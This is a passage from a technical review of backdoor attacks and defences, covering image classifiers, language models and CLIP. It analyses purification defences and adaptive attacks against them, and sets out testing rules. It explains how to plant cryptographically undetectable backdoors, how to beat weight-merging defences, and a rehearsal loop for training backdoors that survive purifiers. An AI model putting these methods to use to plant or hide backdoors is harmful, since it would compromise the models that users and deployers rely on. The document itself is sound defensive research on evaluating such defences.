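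Zero covariance also doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. Suppose clean pictures score 0 after the projection, while triggered ones score +5 half the time and −5 the other half. The covariance is zero, yet the backdoor still works on half the triggered pictures. The theorem doesn't limit the loss of clean accuracy either, which matters because c may lie close to a direction that the classifier needs. In a real network, nonlinear layers follow the polarizer, so equal averages at the polarizer do not guarantee equal averages at the output.

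### Bounding backdoor risk by adversarial risk

The second theorem is more useful because it concerns the attack success rate directly. Let D be a set of pictures from classes other than the target T, x_Δ a picture with the trigger, h the defended model and ρ the perturbation budget. The theorem has two conditions. The undefended model must label every triggered picture T, which Zhu and colleagues call being "fully backdoored", and the trigger must fit the budget, so that ‖x_Δ − x‖ ≤ ρ. Then

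$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[h(x_\Delta) = T\right]}_{\text{backdoor risk}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \mathbb{1}\left[h(x + \delta) = T\right]}_{\text{adversarial risk}}$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The proof is that the trigger is one of the perturbations δ that the right-hand side allows, so if the trigger works on a picture, some allowed perturbation does too.

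The inequality holds for any trigger that meets the two conditions, including one that the attacker changes after seeing the finished model. But many common triggers do not fit the budget. On CIFAR-10, ρ is an L2 norm of 3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing k values by an amount a each gives a norm of a√k:

| Change to a CIFAR-10 picture | Values changed | Change to each | L2 norm | Within the budget? |
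|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 colour patch, full range | 27 | 1 | 5.2 | no |
| 3 by 3 colour patch, half the range | 27 | 0.5 | 2.6 | yes |
| Pattern blended into the whole picture | 3,072 | 0.06 | 3.3 | no |
| Fainter pattern over the whole picture | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.7 | yes |

The same trigger can be within the budget on one picture and outside it on another. The white square in Zhu and colleagues' BadNets tests is within the budget only if the corner it covers is already at least 42% as bright as white. The Blended trigger, mixed in at 20%, is within it only if the root-mean-square difference between the original and the mixed-in picture is less than about 0.27 per value. On Tiny ImageNet, the patch and the pictures are twice as wide and the budget is doubled to 6, so these cut-offs stay the same.

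The table depends on the pixel scale. BackdoorBench's *defense.npd*, the documentation for the polarizer's code, lists the size and type of the norm limit but not the scale. A scale of 0 to 255 is implausible, because a norm of 3 would then allow a change of only 0.05 brightness levels per value. But many image classifiers standardise their inputs, which for CIFAR-10 means dividing by about 0.25. If the limit applied to standardised values, it would be only about 0.75 on the 0-to-1 scale, and every change in the table would exceed it.

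The condition that the model is fully backdoored rarely holds exactly. On CIFAR-10, for example, Adap-Blend worked on only 74.28% of pictures before the defence. If the trigger works on a share *a* of pictures in the undefended model, the backdoor risk is at most the adversarial risk plus 1 − *a*, which adds 25.72 percentage points for Adap-Blend. But this bound is useless against an attacker who looks for pictures that the undefended model labels "cat" and the defended system labels "plane", because *a* is then very small.

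Even when both conditions hold, the theorem only guarantees that the attack success rate is no higher than the adversarial risk, and nobody has computed that risk for a polarizer. The maximum in the formula covers every perturbation within the budget, but training approximates it with five steps of PGD, which can miss perturbations that work. If PGD succeeds on 2% of pictures, the true adversarial risk is at least 2% but could be 60%, and the theorem would then allow any attack success rate up to 60%.

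The true figure is probably high. The full-access search for changed triggers usually fooled even clean CIFAR-10 networks with changes within this budget, though it started from pictures that already had a trigger. If a polarized network is about as easy to fool, the bound rules out very little. The success rates that Zhu and colleagues measured are far lower than the theorem guarantees, but they are evidence about the triggers tested, and the theorem does not extend that evidence to other triggers.

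### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

An attacker who controls the training can sometimes hide a backdoor so well that finding it would mean breaking a cryptographic assumption. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

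"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how to hide a backdoor from two kinds of defender. The first kind can only query the model, and the backdoor for this case uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key. The attacker treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature, and adds a small circuit to the network that checks whether the signature is valid for the message. If it is, the circuit replaces the network's output with whatever answer the attacker wants.

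This backdoor construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. A defender who inspects the weights might notice the checking circuit, but even with the weights, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

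For a polarizer, this is the worst case. The defender's PGD search would never find a valid signature, so the surrogates would be unrelated to the real trigger. An independent tester's reactivation attack would also miss the trigger, because the tester does not have the key. The attacker would still have a working trigger for every input unless the layer happened to block the circuit's signal.

The second defender has every weight and all the training data. Here the construction applies to a specific kind of network with one hidden layer, which uses random Fourier features:

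$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\right)\right)$$

The training procedure draws the weights g_i and the shifts b_i at random and learns only the w_i. The attacker follows this procedure honestly but replaces the random draws. They choose a secret key k and draw weights for which ⟨g_i, k⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the picture then moves every cosine by half a turn:

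$$\cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i, x + k\rangle + b_i)\right) \approx \cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i) + \pi\right) = -\cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\right)$$

Adding the key k to an input changes the sign of every cosine term, and therefore of their sum, so the classifier gives the opposite answer. Without k, distinguishing the weights from ordinary random numbers requires solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden sparse pattern in random data. The cosine version has a practical weakness, because anyone who sees a picture with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key.

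Progress against lattice cryptography affects this construction only if it applies to arbitrary lattices. Some encryption schemes use lattices with extra algebraic structure to save computation, and an algorithm that exploits this structure would not work on lattices without it. The query-only construction does not depend on lattices, because it can use any signature scheme built from a one-way function.

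Neither construction is a backdoored image classifier like those the polarizer's designers tested. The cosine network's first layer is drawn at random and never trained afterward, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would persist if that layer were trained. They do prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer and a modest increase in size, so that it gives the same outputs but the gradient of every loss with respect to its weights is zero. Fine-tuning by gradient descent then never changes the network. A defender would probably notice that training had no effect, and the theorem does not cover the weights of a new layer that the defender inserts.

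Attackers who can only poison data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger (the "verifier") affects training only through the labels of the poisoned data. If a training procedure can plant the backdoor from a set of labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers just as well. The attacker therefore can't plant a verifier that is too hard for the defender to learn. For example, if the planted backdoor responds to 95% of triggers and 1% of other inputs, the defender's copy is wrong about whether an input is a trigger at most 5% of the time.

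Kaneko confirmed this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text, and both did no better than chance when it was a cryptographically hard pattern. The result assumes that the defender has examples of real triggers, perhaps from an investigation after an attack. A defender who trains a polarizer usually has none, and the theorem does not help find the first ones.

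### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A backdoor that cannot be detected may still be removable, just as washing your hands removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none. The crudest method is to discard the model and train a new one, which removes any backdoor without looking for it. The open question is when a defender can remove a backdoor for less than the cost of training a new model.

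In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested averaging the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the input. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the triggered and original inputs get nearly the same average. Like the polarizer's second theorem, this protects only against changes up to a size the defender chooses in advance. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and Goldwasser and colleagues explain how to adapt their signature construction to do this. More noise also makes the classifier less accurate.

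A second problem with averaging is that it works only if the model is right at most points near the input. An attacker who controls the model can corrupt all of those points without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by querying the model at random points from the whole range of possible inputs. A model that passes an accuracy test is right at most of those points, whatever the attacker did elsewhere.

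This only helps if the answers at distant points determine the answer at the input in question, as they do when the true labels follow a simple rule. Suppose the true rule is y = 2x + 1 and the attacker has changed the model's answer at x = 3 from 7 to 50. The defender queries the model at two random points instead, say 5 and 8, gets 11 and 17, draws a line through them and reads off 7 at x = 3. If the answer at one of the random points is corrupted, the line will be wrong, so the defender repeats the process many times and takes the median.

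With n input values instead of one, the defender picks two random points on a line through the input. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not depend on n. But to guarantee a prediction within δ of the ideal one, the basic method needs a model that is within δ/(20n) of the truth on most inputs. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.0000016. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, an improved method that uses some labelled data increases the error by a factor of order n^0.9 instead of n. For a polynomial of degree d, the factor is of order (nd²)^d.

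These are local methods, which clean one prediction at a time. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a global method, which produces a whole clean model. It applies when the inputs are lists of n yes-or-no values and the labels are close to what they call a τ-heavy function. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends only on whether the number of "yes" values in some subset is odd or even. In a τ-heavy function, every weight that is not zero has a size of at least τ. Examples include functions that depend on only a few of the inputs and decision trees with few levels. The defender proceeds in two steps:

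1. Query the suspect model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds every parity that has a large weight in it. An accurate model must give each parity of the true function a weight of at least τ/2, so the attacker cannot hide any of them.
2. Estimate the weight of each parity from fresh labelled data and build a new model from these estimates.

The defender uses the attacker's model only to speed up the search for the right parities, and the new model is almost exactly what the defender would have got by starting from an honest model. For functions that involve about log n inputs at a time, this method takes polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that learning the same functions from random examples alone takes more than polynomial time.

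All these methods make assumptions about the data, but the only thing they assume about the suspect model is its accuracy, which the defender can check. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some assumption about the data is unavoidable. Their own assumptions fit image recognition badly. The proofs require inputs spread evenly over a known region, whereas photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, and nobody has found a low-degree polynomial in the pixels that can tell cats from dogs. Goldwasser and colleagues call the results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models in future.

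### Certificates against poisoned training data

A certified defence gives each prediction with a proof that it would have been the same had an attacker changed up to a certain amount of the training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes how researchers adapted randomized smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples, to produce such proofs. They treat the whole process, from the training set to a single prediction, as one function. The defender trains many models on randomly altered copies of the training set and takes a majority vote. Weber and colleagues added noise to the pixels to protect against backdoor patterns, and Rosenfeld and colleagues applied the same idea to labels.

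The size of the guarantee follows from the standard result for Gaussian noise. If the attacker changes r training images by a norm of ‖δ‖ each, the vote cannot change as long as

$$\sqrt{r}\,\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the shares of models that vote for the first and second labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose σ is 1, as large as the whole brightness range, and the vote is 99% to 1%. The right-hand side is then 2.33, so a single full-range 3 by 3 patch, with a norm of 5.2, exceeds the guarantee. An attacker who puts that patch on 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images, makes a total change with a norm of 260.

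Another approach, bagging, trains each model on a small random subset of the data, so that most subsets contain none of the poisoned samples if there are only a few. It allows triggers of any size but only a limited number of poisoned samples. With 5% of the data poisoned, a random subset of 13 images has only a 51% chance of containing no poison, and 13 images are too few to train a useful classifier. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) notes that certified defences have mostly used simple bagging or random label flips. Its framework lets the defender combine several kinds of randomness and covers a wider range of attackers.

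Diffusion models can reduce the accuracy lost to the noise. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) uses a ready-made diffusion model to clean the training images before training. It defends against attacks that slightly alter about 1% of the training images, leave the labels correct and make the trained model misclassify one chosen picture. The defence reduced the success rates of seven such attacks to between 0% and 16%, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Those rates were measured against known attacks. The certificate covers only perturbations within a norm limit, so a bright patch may fall outside it, as it falls outside the polarizer's budget.

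These certificates also require control over training. Purification layers are usually used by people who download a finished model, and they cannot add noise to training data that an attacker has already used.

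## How backdoor defences are tested today

About 58% of 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 consider an adaptive attacker. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed the papers by hand in *SoK*, and nearly all of them came from nine leading AI and security conferences. The share was about 67% at the security conferences and 55% at the AI conferences. In their introduction, Abad, Krček and colleagues write that researchers "almost never" test defences against such attackers, but their count contradicts this.

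A paper can count towards the 58% even if its test is weak. The neural polarizer is one of the 183 defences, and its single test with an adversarially trained backdoor would presumably be enough to include it in the 58%. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that considering an adaptive attacker doesn't by itself show that a defence works. Tramèr and colleagues gave good reason to agree in 2020, when they broke thirteen defences even though most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks too.

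The typical evaluation is narrow in other ways too. Over 73% of the defences use CIFAR-10 or MNIST, while only about 20% use the full ImageNet. (In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues write that 73% use *only* those two small datasets, but this seems inconsistent with their finding that most papers use three.) Most papers try between one and five attacks, usually including BadNets and Blended, and none of the five most popular attacks is newer than 2021. Nine papers measure how stealthy their attacks are, and about 5% report how long the defence takes to run. An attacker could therefore pick a recent trigger that most of these defences were never tested against.

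### Standard attacks on a larger dataset

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments on about fifteen defences, using four network architectures, poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, and the MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet datasets. They tested the defences against five published attacks. Two of these, AdvDoor and Narcissus, are harder to defend against than the usual ones, and Narcissus leaves the labels correct. The successful runs alone took more than 170 days of computing.

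Most of the defences failed on ImageNet, either because the backdoor survived or because the model stopped working. These are the results for five of them, in per cent. The CIFAR-100 figures are averages at each poisoning rate, and the ranges show how the averages varied between rates.

| Defence | CIFAR-100: attack success | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 21–33 | 62–65 | clean accuracy collapsed |
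| i-BAU | 25–26 | 38–40 | clean accuracy collapsed |
| PDB, applied during training | 21–37 | 61–65 | did not finish within ten hours |
| BaDExpert, a detector | 67–99 | 80–82 | most attacks still worked |
| Metasift, applied to the data before training | 8–68 | 9–13 | attack success at most 1, clean accuracy 66–80 |

Metasift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, and it worked with all four architectures. But on CIFAR-100 it left models with only 12.6% clean accuracy, even when there was no backdoor. It also needs the training data, so it can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model.

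These failures came from published attacks that nobody had adjusted to the defences, so they did not require an informed attacker. Poor tuning may partly explain the failures. Abad and colleagues used every defence with its default settings, which its designers had often chosen on small datasets, and they say this probably underestimates several of the methods. But a defender facing an unknown backdoor cannot measure the attack success rate, and so would have trouble tuning the defences better.

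The experiments did not include a purification layer. Zhu and colleagues tested the polarizer on datasets no larger than Tiny ImageNet, where it already reduced clean accuracy more than it did on CIFAR-10.

Chance also affects the results. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was mostly stable, but the attack success rate varied a lot between runs for more than half of the defences. A difference of a few points may therefore mean very little if the test was run only once.

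### Lethe: subtracting a clean model

Several designers of newer purifiers have published tests against attackers who know the method. The four purifiers covered here all protect language models or models that combine pictures and text, and all change the model's weights.

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a customer pays an untrustworthy company to train a language model. The customer trains a second model on a small clean part of the data, usually 10%, and merges the two by mixing their weights. Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of keywords to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from a trigger, but most of the protection comes from merging.

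The informed attacker trains a clean model too and subtracts it from the backdoored one before delivery. A simplified version of the merge shows what this can achieve. Let θ₀ be the weights of the original model, b the change that the attacker's training made to them, and c the change that clean training makes. If the defender mixes the two models equally, the result is

$$\theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(b + c)$$

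The backdoor is now at half strength and competes with clean knowledge. If the attacker delivers θ₀ + b − c instead, and the defender's clean model matches the attacker's, the merge gives

$$\theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(b - c + c) = \theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}b$$

The subtraction cancels the clean knowledge, but the backdoor is still at half strength. (Lethe normally mixes the weights along an arc instead of a straight line, so this is only approximate.)

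Chen and colleagues tried the adaptive attack on five language models, using a backdoor that needs several trigger words in different parts of the prompt. The models had to label the emotion in a short message. They report that the Lethe defence cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 99.70% to 8.59%, but 99.70% is the success rate of the ordinary attack on Llama. The adaptive attack on Llama succeeded 70.7% of the time before the defence. After the defence, it succeeded between 8.6% and 15.3% of the time across the five models.

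After purification with Lethe, the success rate was 3.6% for the ordinary attack and 13.1% for the adaptive one on GPT2-XL, 3.1% and 15.3% on Llama-2, and 1.2% and 10.6% on DeepSeek-R1. A simple subtraction therefore made the attack about four to nine times as successful and barely reduced clean accuracy on these models, though Lethe still stopped most attempts.

A better attacker would train b so that the backdoor works at half strength. Merging is a weighted sum, so gradients pass through it, and the attacker in this scenario has all the training data, including the clean part the defender uses. They could train many models similar to the defender's clean model, then train b against all of them. Chen and colleagues did not test this attack.

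Lethe's results against ordinary attacks have also proved less stable than they first appeared. In the original tests, it kept the success rate of every attack on text classification below 7%. *Plato's Form*, which has several of the same authors, later tested Lethe on two other language models and reported success rates between 0.3% and 85.8% after purification, depending on the model, the task and the attack. The cause of the higher rates isn't clear, because the models were different and the clean data may have been less suitable.

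### DUP: imitating clean features

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) combines a detector with a purifier. For each incoming text, the detector measures how far the model's internal features are from those of clean texts, and whether the changes from layer to layer mostly follow a single direction. The purifier then trains a copy of the model to give different outputs from the original on flagged texts, while still labelling clean texts correctly.

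Their attacker adds a penalty when planting the backdoor:

$$L = L_{CE} + \alpha \sum_{i} \left\| f_i^{\text{poisoned}} - f_i^{\text{clean}} \right\|_2$$

L_CE is the ordinary training loss, f_i is the features at layer i, and the clean texts come from the target class. The attack pulls the features of triggered texts towards those of real target-class texts in every layer. It resembles the attack Yi and colleagues used against BadActs, but uses a better comparison group.

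These are the attack success rates after purification, in per cent, for BERT on film reviews:

| Trigger | Ordinary attack | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1.64 | 3.51 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Biblical style | 5.81 | 12.28 |
| Sentence structure | 5.48 | 8.44 |

The penalty helped the attacker in three of the four cases and doubled the success rate in two of them, but most attacks still failed. Hu and colleagues call this a slight decline. Their explanation is that the layer-to-layer changes still reveal triggered texts when the distances no longer do.

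That explanation needs more evidence. If the features matched in every layer, the changes between layers would match too, so a strong enough penalty would remove both signals. In their tests with ordinary attacks on BERT, removing the layer-to-layer measure lowered the detector's AUC by only 0.01 to 1.04 percentage points. They don't report how well the detector does against the penalised backdoors, which would show whether this measure saved the defence.

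Hu and colleagues tested only one value of α, 250, which they took from earlier work. A larger value might hide the trigger better or stop the backdoor from working, and finding the balance would require testing a range of values. They also report success rates for the penalised attacks only after purification, so some of those attacks may have been weak even before it.

### ProtoPurify: amplifying the backdoor

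*Plato's Form* tests its prototype-based purifier, ProtoPurify, against an attacker who knows about the defence and amplifies the backdoor in advance. At the only amplification strength that left the model usable, the attack's average success rates after purification were 8.6% and 11.1% on the two tasks.

Without any amplification, the averages after purification were 9.7% and 9.8%, so the informed attacker gained almost nothing. An attacker who also had the defender's exact prototype did slightly worse, at 7.8% and 8.0%. Extra knowledge should never hurt an attacker, who is free to ignore it, so these figures suggest that the attack made poor use of what it knew. (They are averages over four kinds of backdoor; the worst single result was 15.2%.)

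The amplification even damaged some backdoors before the defender did anything. On the emotion task, the success rate of VPI, an attack triggered by a topic instead of a particular word, fell from 98.8% to 26.3% when the attacker amplified it without knowing the prototype.

*Plato's Form* also tested a prototype built from only ten simulated backdoors instead of the usual fifty. After purification, the attack's success rate was between 5.3% and 11.6% when the ten had the same types of trigger as the real attack, and between 23.8% and 37.2% when the defender picked them at random. An attacker might therefore do better with a type of trigger the defender hasn't simulated than with a stronger version of a familiar one, but the published adaptive test covers only the stronger version.

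### GARD: rehearsing the purification

The most demanding of these tests concerns CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) purifies CLIP's image encoder, the part that turns a picture into a list of numbers. Like the polarizer's training, GARD searches for perturbations of clean pictures, but it looks for those that move the encoder's output furthest from its output for the clean picture, rather than guessing a target label.

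For each picture, GARD runs two searches, one for a faint pattern across the whole image and one for a small patch. It then adjusts the encoder until the altered pictures give nearly the same output as the clean ones. When Wang and colleagues left out the patch search, BadCLIP, a backdoor triggered by a patch, still worked 99.84% of the time. Without the whole-image search, BadVision, whose trigger is spread over the whole picture, worked 36.63% of the time. With both searches, no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time in twelve combinations of attack and encoder.

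Their attacker knows the searches, the losses and all the settings. They gave this attacker two strategies:

- Simulated purification. Every five steps of training, the attacker copies the current model, applies two GARD updates to the copy, and adjusts the backdoor so that it still works in the purified copy.
- Hiding from the searches. The attacker runs GARD's two searches during training and teaches the model to resist the perturbations they find, so that the defender's searches will have less to work with. Zhu and colleagues' attack on the polarizer used a similar idea.

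Each strategy produced backdoors that worked at least 97% of the time before the defence. After GARD, attacks that simulated purification succeeded 0.01% of the time with BadCLIP and 0.76% with BadVision. Attacks designed to hide from the searches succeeded 0.09% of the time with BadCLIP and 0.06% with BadVision.

This test gives better evidence than the other three because the attacker practises on the defence itself. But the attacker rehearsed only two updates, while the real defence goes through 20,000 pictures ten times, which is about 1,560 updates if it handles 128 pictures at a time. Gloaguen and colleagues simulated 50 steps when they planted behaviour that survived later fine-tuning. An attacker who prepares for two updates might plant a backdoor that survives the first few and disappears long before the end.

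In three of the four cases, the adapted backdoor was also easier to remove than the ordinary one, which had left 0.82% with BadCLIP and 0.63% with BadVision. Either GARD is very hard to adapt to, or these attacks were poorly adapted. Giving the attacker longer to adapt would help show which.

### The four tests side by side

The last column gives attack success rates after purification. For ProtoPurify these are averages over four attacks.

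| Defence | What the attacker knew | What the attacker did | Optimised through the defence? | Variants tried | Ordinary attack → adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethe | that the defender merges in a clean model | subtracted a clean model | no | one, on five language models | 1.2–3.6% (three models) → 8.6–15.3% (all five) |
| DUP | that the defence inspects features | trained triggered texts to have clean-looking features | no | one penalty weight, four triggers | 0.2–5.8% → 0–12.3% |
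| ProtoPurify | the method, and in one version the exact prototype | amplified the backdoor's part of the weights | no | three strengths, two of them unusable | 9.7–9.8% → 7.8–11.1% |
| GARD | the method and all its settings | trained the backdoor to survive purification, or to hide from its searches | yes, but only two updates at a time or only the searches | two strategies, two backdoors | 0.6–0.8% → 0.01–0.8% |

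All four defences blocked most of the attacks that their designers aimed at them. These results matter because each attack targets something the defence relies on, and an attacker who reads the paper might well try it first. The designers also did more than many of their colleagues, since about two papers in five don't consider an informed attacker, by Abad and colleagues' count.

The tests provide less evidence about an attacker who keeps trying. Three of the four used one basic idea, and the designers adjusted it little or not at all after seeing it fail. This is understandable, because each attempt means planting a new backdoor in a large model and running the whole defence again. A real attacker faces the same work but has more reason to do it, and needs only one attempt to succeed.

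In all four tests, the attacker also plants a trigger in the model in advance and then presents that same trigger. None of the designers searched for a changed trigger that would work on the purified model, although Zhu and colleagues' reactivation attack had been public since 2024 and had worked on CLIP.

The evidence on purification layers is indirect. GARD can change every weight in the encoder, whereas a polarizer can change only its own weights. Polarizers also train so quickly that an attacker could simulate the whole training run instead of two updates.

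### How much clean data the defender has

Purifiers learn what to preserve, and often what to remove, from clean examples. GARD's results changed dramatically when Wang and colleagues gave it fewer pictures. These are the success rates of the two ordinary backdoors after purification, in per cent:

| Clean pictures | Pictures per class | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 14.62 | 87.59 |
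| 5,000 | 5 | 3.75 | 61.10 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2.10 | 15.91 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Clean accuracy for BadVision was nearly the same with 1,000 pictures (59.81%) as with 20,000 (60.39%). A defender who can measure only clean accuracy would therefore not notice that the backdoor in the 1,000-picture model still works almost nine times out of ten.

Wang and colleagues also compared GARD with older defences for CLIP. In the main comparison, three of these used 500,000 captioned pictures. When they used the same 20,000 ImageNet pictures as GARD, they did much worse against several attacks. With CleanCLIP, for example, the success rate of BadNets rose from 31.46% to 99.79%. With PAR, another fine-tuning defence, the success rate of BadCLIP rose from 19.59% to 99.86%. The kind of data changed along with the amount, so the smaller number of pictures may not explain the whole difference. InverTune,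 which reconstructs the trigger before removing it, depended less on the amount. Its results changed by less than seven points on each of the six attacks when the number of pictures was cut from 50,000 to 20,000.

The language-model purifiers show the same tendency to different degrees. Chen and colleagues varied the clean share of Lethe's data from 5% to 80% and found that a larger share reduced successful attacks but required more computing, so they settled on 10% as a compromise. DUP's detector still did well with 200 clean texts, but Hu and colleagues didn't test the purification that follows at that size.

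Polarizers need far fewer pictures in total than GARD, but they too can lose protection against some attacks, such as Trojan, when clean data is scarce.

Defenders may find it harder to get enough suitable data than researchers do in these experiments. Researchers usually take the clean examples from the same dataset as the model's training data. Someone who downloads a model from a public site often can't do that, and Abad and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that the defender has similar data from another source. They list developing defences that don't depend on clean training data as an open problem.

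An attacker can exploit a shortage of clean data without knowing much about the defence, by publishing models for tasks where such data is rare, such as an unusual type of medical scan. Wang and colleagues ran their two informed attacks against the full version of GARD, which uses 20,000 pictures by default. When GARD has only 1,000 pictures, BadVision survives without any preparation. Nobody has measured how much an informed attacker would gain between those two sizes.

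## What an adaptive test of a backdoor purifier should require

Two published sets of guidelines cover part of what a convincing test needs. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues is detailed, but it deals with adversarial examples and explicitly excludes attackers who backdoor the model. In the backdoor guidelines appended to their 2025 review, Abad and colleagues tell designers always to test against an adaptive attacker, but they don't explain how to build one.

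Testing a purifier requires further rules because the attacker can act both before the purifier exists and after it is in place. The table gives a full set of rules, with a documented failure that motivates each one. "No" in the last column marks a rule that appears in neither set of guidelines and is instead synthesized from failures in published tests.

| Rule | Failure behind it | Published as a rule? |
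|---|---|---|
| Write down the threat model first | "White-box" tests of the representation guided denoiser ignored the denoiser | Yes, for adversarial examples |
| Attack at poisoning, training and inference time | Lethe, DUP, ProtoPurify and GARD faced only triggers planted in advance | No |
| Train the backdoor against full copies of the purifier | GARD's attacker rehearsed two updates out of roughly 1,560 | No |
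| Search for a new trigger afterwards | Changed triggers raised average attack success from 17% to 94% against six defences | No |
| Attack each assumption behind the defence | The original polarizer can fail when it guesses the wrong target label | In general terms, for adversarial examples |
| Include triggers beyond the training budget | GARD trained without patches left a patch backdoor working 99.84% of the time | No |
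| Test the model with the purifier removed | DUP's designers did not report how well their adaptive attacks worked before purification | Partly, for adversarial examples |
| Check that the attack itself works | Faulty gradients made PixelDefend and DiffPure look stronger than they were | Yes, for adversarial examples |
| Run the same attacks on clean models | A search for changed triggers also fooled most clean CIFAR-10 networks | No |
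| Report the worst case | Averages hide the attack that an informed attacker would choose | Yes, for adversarial examples |
| Repeat the test with several seeds | Attack success varied widely between runs for many defences | Yes, for backdoors |
| Release code and models, and report compute | Few papers on backdoor defences give running times | Yes, between the two sets |

Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that some useless defences would pass every item, and they note that adversarial training with PGD, one of the strongest defences known at the time, fails at least one. The same caution applies to the longer list above. Popovic and colleagues showed how a defence can pass a checklist and still appear strong only because its gradients are obfuscated.

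### Writing down the claim

A threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that nobody can test a claim of robustness without one. It also protects designers from being judged on attacks they never claimed to stop. If a designer claims that a defence resists perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.5, an attack with a larger norm may be interesting research, but it does not break the defence.

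A purifier's threat model should specify the size of the perturbation, what the attacker controls at each of the three points in time, which triggers they may use, and what the defender keeps secret. It should also give the lowest clean accuracy a buyer would accept and the attack success rate at which the designer would concede the defence had failed. Designers should set these numbers before they run the attacks, because afterwards it is tempting to call any result "slight" or "moderate".

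Zhu and colleagues' threat model for the neural polarizer does not limit the trigger's size. A test with a large, bright patch is therefore fair, even though the layer trains only on perturbations with norms up to 3. If the layer fails that test, its designers could still defend a narrower claim with a stated size limit.

### Attacks before the purifier exists

An attacker who can only poison data still chooses the trigger and the poisoning rate. Abad and colleagues recommend testing against attacks that hide in different places, rather than many attacks of the same kind. For example, Adap-Blend hides in the network's features but not in the picture, WaNet does the reverse, and Grond hides in the picture, the features and the weights. The test should also include simple attacks, because a defence that does well against sophisticated attacks may still fail against BadNets, the oldest one.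 Compatibility clustering, one of the defences Abad and colleagues tried, left BadNets with a success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100.

An attacker who controls the training can rehearse. With a purification layer, the rehearsal could go like this:

1. Train m copies of the purifier for the current network, each with different clean images and a different random seed.
2. Hold the copies fixed and adjust the network's weights until the trigger works through all of them.
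3. Train new copies for the adjusted network, and repeat until success on new copies stops rising.
4. Hand the network to a tester, who trains purifiers on images and seeds that the attacker never used and measures the attack success rate on those.

In the second step, the attacker minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_x\left[-\log s_T(x_\Delta; w, \theta_j)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[-\log s_y(x; w)\right]$$

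Here w is the network's weights, θ_j is the parameters of the jth copy, and s_T(x_Δ; w, θ_j) is the probability that the model with that copy gives to the target label T on a triggered picture. The second term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary training loss on clean pictures without a purifier. The fourth step matters because a backdoor that works only through the copies used in its training would not help a real attacker.

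No published test has done this with a purification layer. Two examples come closest. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared language models for later fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues, in their 2024 reactivation study, computed changed triggers on imitated defences, but the attacker imitated the defence only after planting the backdoor.

### Attacks on the finished model

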